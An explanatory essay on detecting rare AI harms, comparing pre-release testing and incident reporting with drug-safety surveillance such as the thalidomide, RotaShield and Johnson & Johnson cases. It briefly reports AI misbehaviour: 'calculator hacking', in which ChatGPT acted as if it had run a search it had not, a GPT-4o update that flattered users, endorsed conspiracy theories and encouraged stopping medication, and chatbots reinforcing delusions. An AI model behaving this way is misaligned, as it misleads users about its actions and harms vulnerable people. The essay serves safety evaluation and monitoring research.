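# Learning from rare AI harms before they happen again

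## Why rare failures escape testing

A rare failure is a harmful behaviour that an AI system shows in so small a share of uses that ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it. Some are so serious that researchers should not wait for enough cases to study. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, might answer questions about household chemicals safely for years and then, once in several million conversations, tell someone how to make a poison gas. Researchers learning from such failures draw on machine learning, statistics and the study of accidents, as well as medicine, which has long dealt with drug reactions too rare for trials to detect. The central question is whether further training can remove a rare, catastrophic failure before it hurts anyone.

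Rare failures escape testing partly because tests cover far fewer queries than deployment does. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical test set has hundreds or thousands of questions, while deployed models process billions of queries a day. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used a larger set of about 1.3 million real conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They acknowledge that a test of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it even once is about one in ten. Over a billion conversations, the same failure would happen about a hundred times.

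### How developers shape and check a model

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The model learns language and facts this way, along with many habits that nobody chose. Safety training comes later and uses examples or rewards to try to make the model's behaviour safer. In example-based fine-tuning, the developer supplies requests paired with good replies, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make similar replies more likely. In reward-based training, the model produces its own replies, people or another model score them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Neither method lets the developer turn a single behaviour on or off directly. The developer supplies cases and hopes that the model generalises, meaning that it behaves equally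 well in situations the cases did not include.

Developers can also use system instructions and filters, which are quicker to change than the model's weights. System instructions are text that the developer places before the user's first message to tell the model how to behave, though the model does not always follow them. Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that check requests or replies and block any that look dangerous.

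Developers check whether any of this has worked by running the model on test inputs. Some inputs come from fixed lists, and others come from red-teaming, in which people or other models search for inputs that make the model behave badly. People can't read a million replies, so another model usually grades them using a written description of the behaviour to look for. Williams and colleagues used such graders for 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use.

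Graders also make errors. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared twelve versions of the instructions for one grader. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the grader judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and across the models tested, rewording alone accounted for most of the variation. Such errors make the measured rate of a common failure less accurate, but they can ruin a test for rare ones. If a failure occurs once in a million replies and the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, there will be about a thousand false alarms for each real case.

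### What a clean test still allows

Suppose that a developer tests *n* conversations and finds no failure. How high could the true failure rate still be? Call the rate *p*. Each conversation passes with probability 1 − *p*, and if the conversations are independent, all *n* pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any rate so high that a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

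(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained it to fellow surgeons who were reporting operations with no complications. They took published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. They calculated that these records were still compatible with rates of such deaths or limb losses from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series. The same arithmetic limits drug trials. In an example from *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024), 3,000 patient-years without a case of liver failure are still compatible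 with one case per 1,000 patient-years.

A language model that gets through a million test conversations without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to 3 per million, or up to 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. The true rate could also be zero. Lowering the upper bound to one in a billion would take three billion conversations without a failure, a test at least as large as the deployment.

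Even this bound is optimistic, because it assumes that the grader catches a failure the first time it occurs. When Williams and colleagues checked ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed more cautiously that their audit would reliably detect a new kind only after ten occurrences, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. With about 700,000 samples, their bound was 29 per million, compared with roughly 4 per million under the rule of three.

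A clean test, one that finds no failures, still provides some evidence. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works at a security company's research lab, calculates how much a clean result should change the view of someone undecided between two hypotheses: that the model fails at a certain rate, or at half that rate. With 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public set, a clean result cuts the odds in favour of the higher rate about fourteenfold if that rate is 1%, but by less than half a per cent if it is one in 100,000. With 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can halve the odds only if the higher rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that existing tests work well for common harms but fall far short for rare, catastrophic ones.

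Kaur also requires that the test inputs represent real use and that good behaviour on them carry over to inputs outside the test. A large sample alone cannot meet either condition. For example, a million variants of one question provide much less evidence than a million independent trials.

### Four reasons a failure stays unseen

The rule of three treats all unseen failures alike. Their causes differ, though, and more testing cures only some of them.

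Some failures escape testing because the inputs that trigger them are rare. For example, a model might fail only when a user writing in a minority language mentions a particular medicine and pastes in a long document. More testing helps, but a situation ten times rarer takes ten times as many conversations to find. Red-teaming can find it sooner if the testers can imagine the situation. Williams and colleagues describe a case that even a very large sample of old conversations could miss, in which a new model comes with new tools and nothing in the old conversations would prompt it to misuse them.

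In other cases, a common input only rarely produces a bad output. A language model normally draws each reply at random from many possible ones, so the same question can get a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given input produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 plainly harmful requests, with no trickery in the wording. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most likely next word. After 10,000 randomly drawn answers to each request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

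With 10,000 answers per request, a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as having failed, even if every answer were harmless. But the same grader scored all five models, and if its error rate was about the same on each, the Olmo result means its mistakes could account for at most about 18% of requests. Most of Llama's 74% must then be real. More testing does find these rare failures, and it takes fairly little effort because the tester only has to ask the same question again. Statistical methods can extend the measurements to inputs and volumes beyond the test, but the tester must still choose which questions are worth asking ten thousand times.

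Some harm may build up only gradually, over many turns of a conversation or over months in which a lonely user comes to depend on the system. A test that scores single replies will miss it, however many replies it covers. Williams and colleagues had the new model generate only the next reply in each recorded conversation, and they report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. But their graders looked for misbehaviour visible in the final reply, so the finding has little bearing on harm that accumulates. People also change how they use a system over time. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. A brief trial with new users would miss these later habits. Longer tests would help, but they require either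 months of waiting or simulated users, who may not behave realistically.

Finally, testing can miss a failure because nobody thought to look for it. With GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which OpenAI's researchers named calculator hacking. In GPT-5.4, a later model, Williams and colleagues measured it in about 35 of every 100,000 replies. A test of that size would have contained dozens of examples, but graders would have passed them all if none had a description of the behaviour. Testing more inputs doesn't help with a failure like this, but asking a broader question about the existing outputs might. In a retrospective check, an automated audit for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour would have found calculator hacking before release. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it rests on one fairly prevalent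 behaviour.

The causes can also combine, and then their probabilities multiply. Suppose that a dangerous situation arises in one conversation in 100,000, and that the model responds to it harmfully one time in 1,000. The failure then occurs once in 100 million conversations. By the rule of three, a tester would need 300 million conversations without a failure to bound the rate at that level. A tester who already knows the situation needs only about 3,000 repetitions without a failure to reach the same bound. A single recorded case is so valuable because it identifies the situation to test.

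### Learning from a single case

Scholars of organisations studied this problem long before language models existed. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) observe that history is sometimes "not generous with experience" and ask how organisations learn from infrequent events. They review two strategies: experiencing the event more richly, and simulating experience that the organisation never had. According to a reader's 2007 notes on the paper, organisations examine more aspects of what happened and try several interpretations of it. They also study events that nearly happened and work through hypothetical histories.

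These methods also apply to AI. Examining a harmful reply in rich detail means recovering the conversation state, which is everything the model had available when it replied: instructions, earlier turns, stored memory and the results of any tools. Investigators can then rerun the model from that point many times, changing one element at a time, which they cannot do with a pilot or a surgeon. Near misses, events that could have led to harm but did not, provide more cases to study. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that organisations deploying AI should make near misses easy to report and have a set routine for turning reports into new tests and policies. The hypothetical histories correspond to synthetic scenarios, which are invented situations, usually written by a model, that developers use for testing and training.

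In the abstract of *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March and colleagues warn that the methods they observed guarantee neither agreement nor valid knowledge. For example, if a filter stops a dangerous reply at the last moment, one engineer may conclude that the model is unsafe and another that the safeguards work. It is also unclear from a single case which of its many features caused the failure, so a developer may train against the wrong one. *Experiencing the Improbable*, a later paper in the same journal, distinguishes between estimating a rare event's probability from frequencies and making sense of it as something unique. AI developers need both, the first to learn how often a failure happens and the second to explain it.

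In practice, learning from a rare harm begins when someone notices it and reports it in enough detail to be useful. Before release, developers search for failures by red-teaming and replaying real conversations, and they estimate the frequency of failures they have never observed. Once they have a case, they turn it into many training scenarios, train the model on them, and patch the instructions, filters or product around the model. Then they have to check that the fix holds in situations the training didn't cover, without waiting for someone else to be harmed.

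## How medicine detects rare drug reactions

Pharmacovigilance is the search for harm that medicines do once people are using them. It exists because the trials that companies run before selling a drug miss rare reactions. *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* (Caster, Norén and Edwards, 2014) attributes this to trials that are too small, too short and limited to patients who are too alike. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has about a one-in-four chance of appearing even once among 3,000 trial patients.

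The search for rare reactions continues after a drug goes on sale. Doctors and patients report suspected reactions, and analysts screen the reports for combinations of drug and reaction that turn up unusually often. Such a combination is called a signal, which means there is enough evidence that the drug may cause the reaction to justify an investigation. Assessors then read the individual cases and judge whether the drug was the likely cause. Epidemiologists look for the same pattern in health records, and regulators respond with a warning, a restriction or a withdrawal.

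### Thalidomide and the first reporting systems

Much of this system dates from the thalidomide disaster. The German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced thalidomide in the late 1950s as a sedative, and doctors soon prescribed it for morning sickness too. Distributors sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe, according to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015). More than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. In the best-known malformation, the long bones of the arm did not form, so the hand was attached close to the shoulder. In 1961 two doctors, Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia, independently identified the drug as the cause. It left the British market that November and most others by 1962, and the wave of malformations ended.

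The birth defects caused by thalidomide were distinctive enough for "alert practitioners" to notice the pattern, as *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* puts it. But no national system collected their observations, and nobody knew how many pregnant women had taken the drug. According to Vargesson, thalidomide damages an embryo between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation, so the harm came to light only at birth, roughly eight months after the dose. Animal tests gave little protection because mice, the usual test animals, are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or primates.

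The United States largely escaped the harm. Frances Kelsey, the physician reviewing the application at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had seen reports of nerve damage in adults who took the drug and worried about its effects in pregnancy. She withheld approval despite pressure to grant it. The unexplained nerve damage was reason enough to hold back the drug, even though nobody had yet linked it to the more serious harm of birth defects.

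Western governments responded by requiring much more testing before sale and setting up national reporting systems. Stricker (2018) judges in *Adverse reaction signal detection methodology in pharmacoepidemiology* that these systems, together with the medical literature, have since been the most effective way to recognise new reactions.

### Reports and the cases they miss

A report of a suspected drug reaction lists at least one suspected drug and one harmful event, and ideally the dose, the dates, the outcome and the patient's medical history. In the United States, anyone can report a suspected vaccine reaction to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), and manufacturers must pass on every report they receive. The World Health Organization (WHO) collects reports from 150 countries in a database called VigiBase.

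Most reactions never reach these databases. A systematic review, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), gathered 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached the official system. In the median study, 94% had not. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, so the true number of reactions could be about six to fifty times the reported number. The median was lower, but still 85%, among studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin detaches. The national programme received reports of 4% of the 674 episodes over six years.

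The share of reactions that people report also changes over time, because news coverage prompts more reports. When Caster and colleagues analysed reports on one vaccine, they used only those made before publicity could distort the count.

### Screening reports for signals

With an unknown share of cases missing, and often no record of how many people took the drug, analysts cannot calculate how frequently a reaction occurs. They can, however, compare reports with other reports. Stricker traces this idea to a 1974 proposal by Finney, who suggested laying the counts out in a two-by-two table. Here is one with invented numbers:

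| | Reports of the reaction | Reports of anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | *a* = 20 | *b* = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 200 | *d* = 99,800 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the reaction's share of reports for the drug of interest by its share for the other drugs:

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = (20/1,000) / (200/100,000) = 0.02/0.002 = 10.

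The reaction makes up ten times as large a share of this drug's reports as of the other drugs' reports.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, counted a drug and reaction pair as a signal if it had at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what would be expected if the drug and reaction were unrelated, in which case a value of 4 or more would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The invented example has a chi-squared value of about 148. They applied these thresholds to British reports from 1996 to 1998 on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports, and found 481 signals. About 70% were already known reactions, which is some reassurance that the method finds real ones. Another 13% were probably effects of the disease being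 treated, and 17% needed further evaluation.

The ratio of observed to expected reports is unreliable when counts are small. If analysts expect 0.01 reports of a certain reaction with a certain drug and one report arrives, the ratio is 100, but the report could easily be a coincidence or a coding mistake. A large database covers thousands of drugs and thousands of reactions, so many such coincidences will occur among the millions of possible pairs.

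Analysts deal with this through Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls a ratio towards 1 (no association) and pulls hardest when there are few data. They first calculate how many reports to expect if drug and reaction were unrelated:

*E* = (reports on the drug × reports of the reaction) / all reports.

In the table above, *E* is 1,000 × 220/101,000, or about 2.2. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of a class of diabetes drugs, uses a simple form of shrinkage in which *O* is the observed number of reports:

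shrunken ratio = (*O* + 0.5) / (*E* + 0.5).

Adding the two halves has the same effect as starting from a weak belief that the drug and the reaction are unrelated and updating it with the data. Twenty reports against 2.2 expected give a raw ratio of 9.2, which shrinks only to 7.7. The ratio for a single report against 0.01 expected shrinks from 100 to 2.9. Analysts also calculate a lower limit for the ratio and usually require it to exceed 1 before they raise a signal. With the formula used in the diabetes study, the lower limit is about 4.5 for the twenty reports and 0.2 for the single one, so only the twenty count as a signal. Both VigiBase and the FDA's database are screened with more elaborate versions of shrinkage, according to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*.

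Candore, Juhlin and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases*, tested 15 screening methods on 220 products in seven databases. No method was best everywhere, and performance depended mainly on where analysts set the threshold rather than on the formula they used. With every method, the share of signals that were correct fell as a product aged. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* attributes this decline to more numerous and varied reports, wider use of the drug and publicity.

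### Why a report ratio is not a risk

A PRR of 10 does not mean that patients on the drug are ten times as likely to have the reaction. If doctors submitted another 1,000 reports of harmless rashes from the drug in the table, its PRR for the serious reaction would fall from 10 to 5, even though patients' risk had not changed.

Caster and colleagues use an invented painkiller to show how much a reaction's share of reports can differ from its true risk. Of 16,000 reports on the painkiller, 400 (2.5%) concern bleeding in the gut. But a million courses of treatment led to only 4,900 cases of bleeding, a risk of 0.49%. The share of reports is about five times the risk because doctors report bleeding more readily than milder complaints.

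The same paper shows that reports can still place limits on the risk. The number of reported cases divided by the number of people treated gives a lower limit, since some cases go unreported. The reaction's share of all the drug's reports gives an upper limit under two conditions: doctors report this reaction at least as readily as others, and the treatment causes on average no more than one harmful episode per patient. The paper tests this method on Pandemrix, a 2009 swine flu vaccine that doctors in Finland and Sweden came to suspect of causing narcolepsy, a disabling sleep disorder, in children and teenagers. By mid-August 2010, 688,566 young people in Finland had received the vaccine, and the authorities had 177 reports for this age group, one of which was of narcolepsy. This gave limits of about 1.5 and 5,600 cases per million. A later study found 46 cases, or 67 per million, which was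 within the limits, but the range was far too wide to guide a decision.

### From a signal to a decision

After screening raises a signal, people have to read the cases. *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* describes how the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden does this. Assessors first set aside reactions that the product information already describes, along with groups of reports that have an obvious alternative explanation or too little detail. Specialists then study the remaining cases and the relevant literature in depth.

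At this stage, called causality assessment, assessors ask whether the reaction followed the drug at a plausible interval, whether something else could explain it, and whether any known biological mechanism could produce it. They also check whether the reaction went away when the patient stopped taking the drug (a positive dechallenge) and whether it came back when the patient took the drug again (a positive rechallenge). Neither check helps much when the reaction is a death or a birth defect.

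Alternative explanations are often hard to rule out because the illness that led someone to take a drug may itself have caused the harm. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. Hammad and colleagues give the example of antidepressants and suicide. Severe depression makes both more likely, so the two can appear together even if the drug does no harm.

*Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018) covers 172 signals that European regulators assessed between 2012 and 2016. Regulators changed the product information after 101 of them and closed the other 71 without action. They made changes after 73% of the signals with a plausible mechanism, compared with 39% of those without, and after 18 of the 20 signals supported by at least three types of evidence. Positive dechallenges and rechallenges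 were somewhat more common among the signals that led to changes, but the difference could have been due to chance. Regulators made 43% of the changes on the basis of case reports alone, without waiting for confirmation from other evidence.

These figures do not give a reliable rate of false signals, because a closed signal may still be real and a label change may be precautionary. Outside the regulators' process, many signals are never properly tested. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, looked for follow-up studies of 56 new suspected reactions that researchers had published after screening report databases, and found none that confirmed a reaction. A later study of one suspected reaction, miscarriage with antiviral drugs, had found no link between the drugs and poor birth outcomes. Part of the problem is that anyone can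 quickly run hundreds of comparisons on a public database and publish the few that look striking.

To confirm a suspected reaction, researchers usually turn to health records, where they can count people who did not take the drug as well as people who did. A cohort study compares how often the reaction occurs in the two groups. In a case-control study, researchers start with people who had the reaction and check whether they were more likely to have taken the drug than similar people who did not have it. Researchers can also screen whole databases without a particular suspicion, but Stricker warns that this greatly increases the number of false signals to investigate.

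### RotaShield, 1998–1999

The rotavirus vaccine RotaShield went through almost all of these steps in little more than a year. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants, and at the time it killed an estimated 600,000 young children a year worldwide. US regulators licensed RotaShield on 31 August 1998. Trials had already hinted at a risk of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. According to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 27 trials of candidate rotavirus vaccines had produced five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 others. Chance could easily explain a difference of that size. The manufacturer listed the condition on the label as a possible reaction, and the government's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring.

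By 7 July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception after rotavirus vaccination. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published that month, compares them with the number of cases that would have occurred anyway. Before the vaccine, the rate among infants in New York was 51 per 100,000 infant-years. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and the weeks following each dose add up to about 29,000 infant-years. At the New York rate, about 15 cases should have occurred within a week of vaccination by chance. VAERS had received 11 reports of cases within that week for doses given before June.

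CDC had reason for concern even though the count alone was reassuring. It knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see, and VAERS had received just four reports of intussusception after any other vaccine in the previous eight years. The timing was also suspicious, as 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Early results from Minnesota and a California health plan also suggested an increased risk, with both showing a rate of around 300 per 100,000 infant-years in the week after vaccination. These rates were based on three infants in Minnesota and one in California, and CDC acknowledged that none of the evidence was conclusive. It still recommended postponing the vaccine on 16 July, because more data would arrive within months and waiting would do little harm while the rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country.

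The larger studies confirmed the suspicion. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* describes a case-control study of 429 infants with intussusception and 1,763 without it. The condition was 37 times as likely three to seven days after a first dose as in unvaccinated infants. In a cohort study of 463,277 children, 56,253 of them vaccinated, it was 30 times as likely. The extra risk was one case per 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999. By the end of the year VAERS had received 112 reports, most of them after news coverage of the suspension. CDC later estimated that about half of all cases had gone unreported.

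The manufacturers of the two vaccines that later replaced RotaShield each ran a trial of more than 60,000 infants, about half of whom received the vaccine. By the rule of three, 30,000 vaccinated infants without a case would rule out a risk above one in 10,000, about the risk RotaShield had carried.

### The Johnson & Johnson pause, 2021

The FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, CDC and FDA (2021) announced that they were reviewing six cases of a rare blood clot in the veins of the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Americans had by then received more than 6.8 million doses, so the reported rate was below one per million. The agencies recommended pausing use of the vaccine that day.

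The American Academy of Family Physicians' *ACIP Updates Recommendations on Johnson & Johnson Vaccine* reports that all six patients were women aged 18 to 48 and that one had died. By 21 April the authorities had counted 15 cases of clotting with low platelets in nearly 8 million doses. Thirteen of the cases were in women aged 18 to 49, and three patients had died.

Advisers then weighed the risk of clots against the risk of the disease. According to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness at the University of Washington, they used a model in which resuming vaccination for all adults would lead to an expected 26 cases of clotting over six months, while preventing 3,926 to 9,395 hospital admissions and 586 to 1,435 deaths. On 23 April the advisers supported resuming use for all adults, with a warning about the clots.

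Both vaccine investigations were fast because the reaction was rare and easy to recognise, it came soon after the dose, and the authorities knew roughly how many doses people had received. According to CDC, RotaShield's reaction was frequent enough for the system to detect, but the paralysis that the old oral polio vaccine caused about once in a million doses is harder to detect, and disorders with a slow or delayed onset are harder still. The clots of 2021 were about as rare as the paralysis, but a brain clot together with low platelets is so unusual that six cases were enough. If the vaccine had instead caused one extra ordinary heart attack per million doses, those cases would have gone unnoticed among the many that happen every week.

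### How far the comparison with AI holds

In some respects AI developers are better placed than drug regulators. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can count the conversations exactly, while CDC had to estimate how many doses of RotaShield doctors had given. The company may also have a full transcript of a suspected case, whereas a drug report often leaves out the dose or the patient's history. And it can change the model for every user within days.

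The greatest advantage is that investigators can repeat a rechallenge as often as they like by rerunning the model from a saved conversation state. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply 10 times in 10,000 attempts when its stored memory contains a certain note about the user, and never in another 10,000 after investigators delete the note. That is strong evidence that the note contributed to the reply, and collecting it puts nobody at risk. But rerunning the model cannot show whether the reply led the user to do something dangerous, or whether the user would have done it anyway.

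The harm usually happens outside the chat log. Someone who acts on bad medical advice may close the app and arrive in hospital two days later, where no form has a question about chatbots. RotaShield also caused harm away from the clinic that gave the dose, but researchers could link vaccination records to hospital records. Linking chat logs to health records would raise serious privacy problems, so for now companies depend on people noticing a connection and using whatever reporting schemes exist. If AI incidents went unreported as often as drug reactions do, a harm that occurred once in 10 million conversations would produce about six reports per billion conversations. Six reports were enough in 2021 only because doctors could see at once that the cases were alike.

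AI products also change faster than medicines. RotaShield was on the market for ten and a half months before CDC suspended its use, and the vaccine did not change in that time. A chatbot may go through several versions in the same period, with new instructions and tools added between versions. If analysts pool the reports, they may blame the current version for a fault that developers have already removed. If they separate them by version, each version may have only one or two cases, and shrinkage will pull its ratio back towards 1. Treating successive versions like related drugs in one class would be a reasonable compromise, so that a failure in one version would be a reason to look harder at the next.

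A comparison group is also hard to find. The RotaShield cohort study included about 407,000 children who had not received the vaccine. As chatbots spread, fewer non-users remain, and they probably differ from users in age, health and many other ways. Confounding by indication is a particular problem with emotional harm, because people already in distress may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. A company can avoid this confounding by randomly assigning users to two versions of its model. The experiment would show which version does more harm, but it would miss any harm both do equally.

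The definition of the reaction is the hardest part to carry over to AI. Doctors confirmed intussusception in all 15 of the first RotaShield infants by X-ray or similar imaging. There is no such test for whether a chatbot encouraged a delusion, and two careful readers of the same transcript may disagree. Hammad and colleagues explain that classification errors that are equally common in both groups usually make a real difference look smaller. For rare events, the effect can be drastic. Suppose a new model encourages delusions in 10 of every 100,000 conversations and the old one in only 1, but a grader also wrongly flags 100 harmless conversations per 100,000 from each. The grader will report about 110 cases for the new model and 101 for the old, so a tenfold increase will look like a 9% increase. AI developers would therefore gain more from narrow, checkable definitions, such as "gave a dose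 above the stated maximum", than from a better ratio.

Drug regulators also have a more modest aim than AI developers, because they do not try to remove the reaction from the drug. Thalidomide is still used to treat complications of leprosy and multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and it is as dangerous to an embryo as it was in 1961. Prescribers protect patients through programmes that check they are not pregnant. Vargesson reports that some leprosy patients in Brazil shared their tablets with people who did not know the danger, and children were again born with the same malformations. AI developers hope to remove the failure by retraining the model. The closest equivalent for RotaShield was its replacement by different vaccines, each of which needed its own very large trial. A retrained model is likewise a new product, and developers cannot establish how safe it is from the old model's record.

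## How harms from deployed AI are noticed and reported

Someone who suspects that a chatbot has harmed a relative may tell the company, a journalist, a lawyer or nobody, whereas doctors know where to report a suspected drug reaction. News of AI harms therefore arrives through several separate channels, and each misses cases that another might catch.

### What companies can see

The company running the model usually has the first chance to notice a failure. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* how developers screen traffic in layers. Fast classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) check requests and replies as they pass. Slower classifiers re-examine whatever the fast ones flag, and other programs periodically search the stored logs. This screening can expose a dangerous reply within seconds.

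But like graders, classifiers can miss unfamiliar misbehaviour, and staff still have to sort real cases from false alarms. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. These incidents include ordinary technical faults, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many harms the monitors miss.

Companies can also summarise conversations in bulk to look for problems they did not anticipate. Anthropic's system Clio groups similar conversations, and the company's model Claude then labels each group. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, note that Clio is meant to reveal unexpected kinds of use. It protects privacy by describing groups rather than individuals, but this makes it poorly suited to rare failures, because a harm in five conversations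 out of a million would probably be hidden in a larger group.

### Users, doctors and lawyers

Users can notice faults that a company's checks missed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users began posting examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues attribute the quick response partly to luck, because the fault affected almost everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots.

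Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing partners and relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues found no comparable public response from OpenAI. They acknowledge that this problem was harder to fix than a bad update, but they also suspect that scattered personal stories put less pressure on a company than thousands of similar posts. Rare failures usually produce scattered stories. Direct complaints to the company could help, but Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that some developers have no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms do not always include a question about what the harm was.

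Doctors see some of the people harmed by chatbots, though perhaps only after weeks of heavy use. If someone mentions the chatbot, a case report can include the medical history that a transcript lacks. Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, call for a public register where health workers, users and families could report harm from chatbots, as they already can for drugs.

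Lawsuits come later still, but they can force a company to hand over internal records that outsiders would not otherwise see. But those records may never become public. Wei and Heim point out that manufacturers in other industries have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects secret.

### Press reports of psychiatric harm

Two reviews published in 2026 show how little anyone can establish from the public record. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) searched Google News for stories in English or French about a specific person whose mental health had deteriorated around the time they were using a chatbot, and found 71 articles describing 36 cases. The search went back to November 2022, but every article was published between September 2025 and January 2026. Either journalists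 rarely covered earlier cases, or the search results favoured recent news.

Suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 articles for which the reviewers could fully code severity. Thirty-four articles relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one drew on police or medical documents. These figures count articles, so a death that five newspapers covered counts five times. They also depend on what editors choose to publish, and editors who would report a suicide may not report that a person became deluded and recovered. Like reports of drug reactions, press stories cannot show how common a harm is, and Chung and colleagues state that such stories cannot establish causality either.

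The research literature does not fill the gap. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) screened 3,137 articles and included 119. Only seven dealt with "AI psychosis", the idea that chatbots can trigger or worsen delusions, and six of those were conceptual. In the seventh, researchers simulated users with increasingly delusional beliefs and found that chatbots reinforced the beliefs to varying degrees, but this could not show how such replies affect real patients.

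Emotional dependence on chatbots has been studied more, in 36 articles, but most of the evidence is correlational. One study that followed people over time found that poor mental health predicted later problematic use, but not the reverse. This is consistent with confounding by indication, though chatbots may still make some of these people worse. To distinguish these possibilities, investigators would need the chat histories of people who became ill, which Diel and colleagues recommend studying.

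### Incident databases

Public databases are meant to preserve cases after they drop out of the news. McGregor (2020) introduced the AI Incident Database in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, after observing that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. Its volunteers and editors collect published reports, mostly news stories, and link those about the same event. The database held more than 750 incidents when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues wrote *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. These include near misses, such as self-driving cars running red lights without hitting anyone. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a similar database that collects news stories automatically.

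Aviation inspired these databases, but *From Incidents to Insights* (Paeth et al., 2025) notes that AI has no equivalent of the specialist teams that investigate air accidents. An editor working from a newspaper article seldom learns which version of a model was running or what instructions it had. Paeth and colleagues found that even reports of car crashes often lacked the technical detail needed to distinguish one failure from another. The researchers also struggled with harms that have no clear beginning or end, and with failures that one system repeats for thousands of people.

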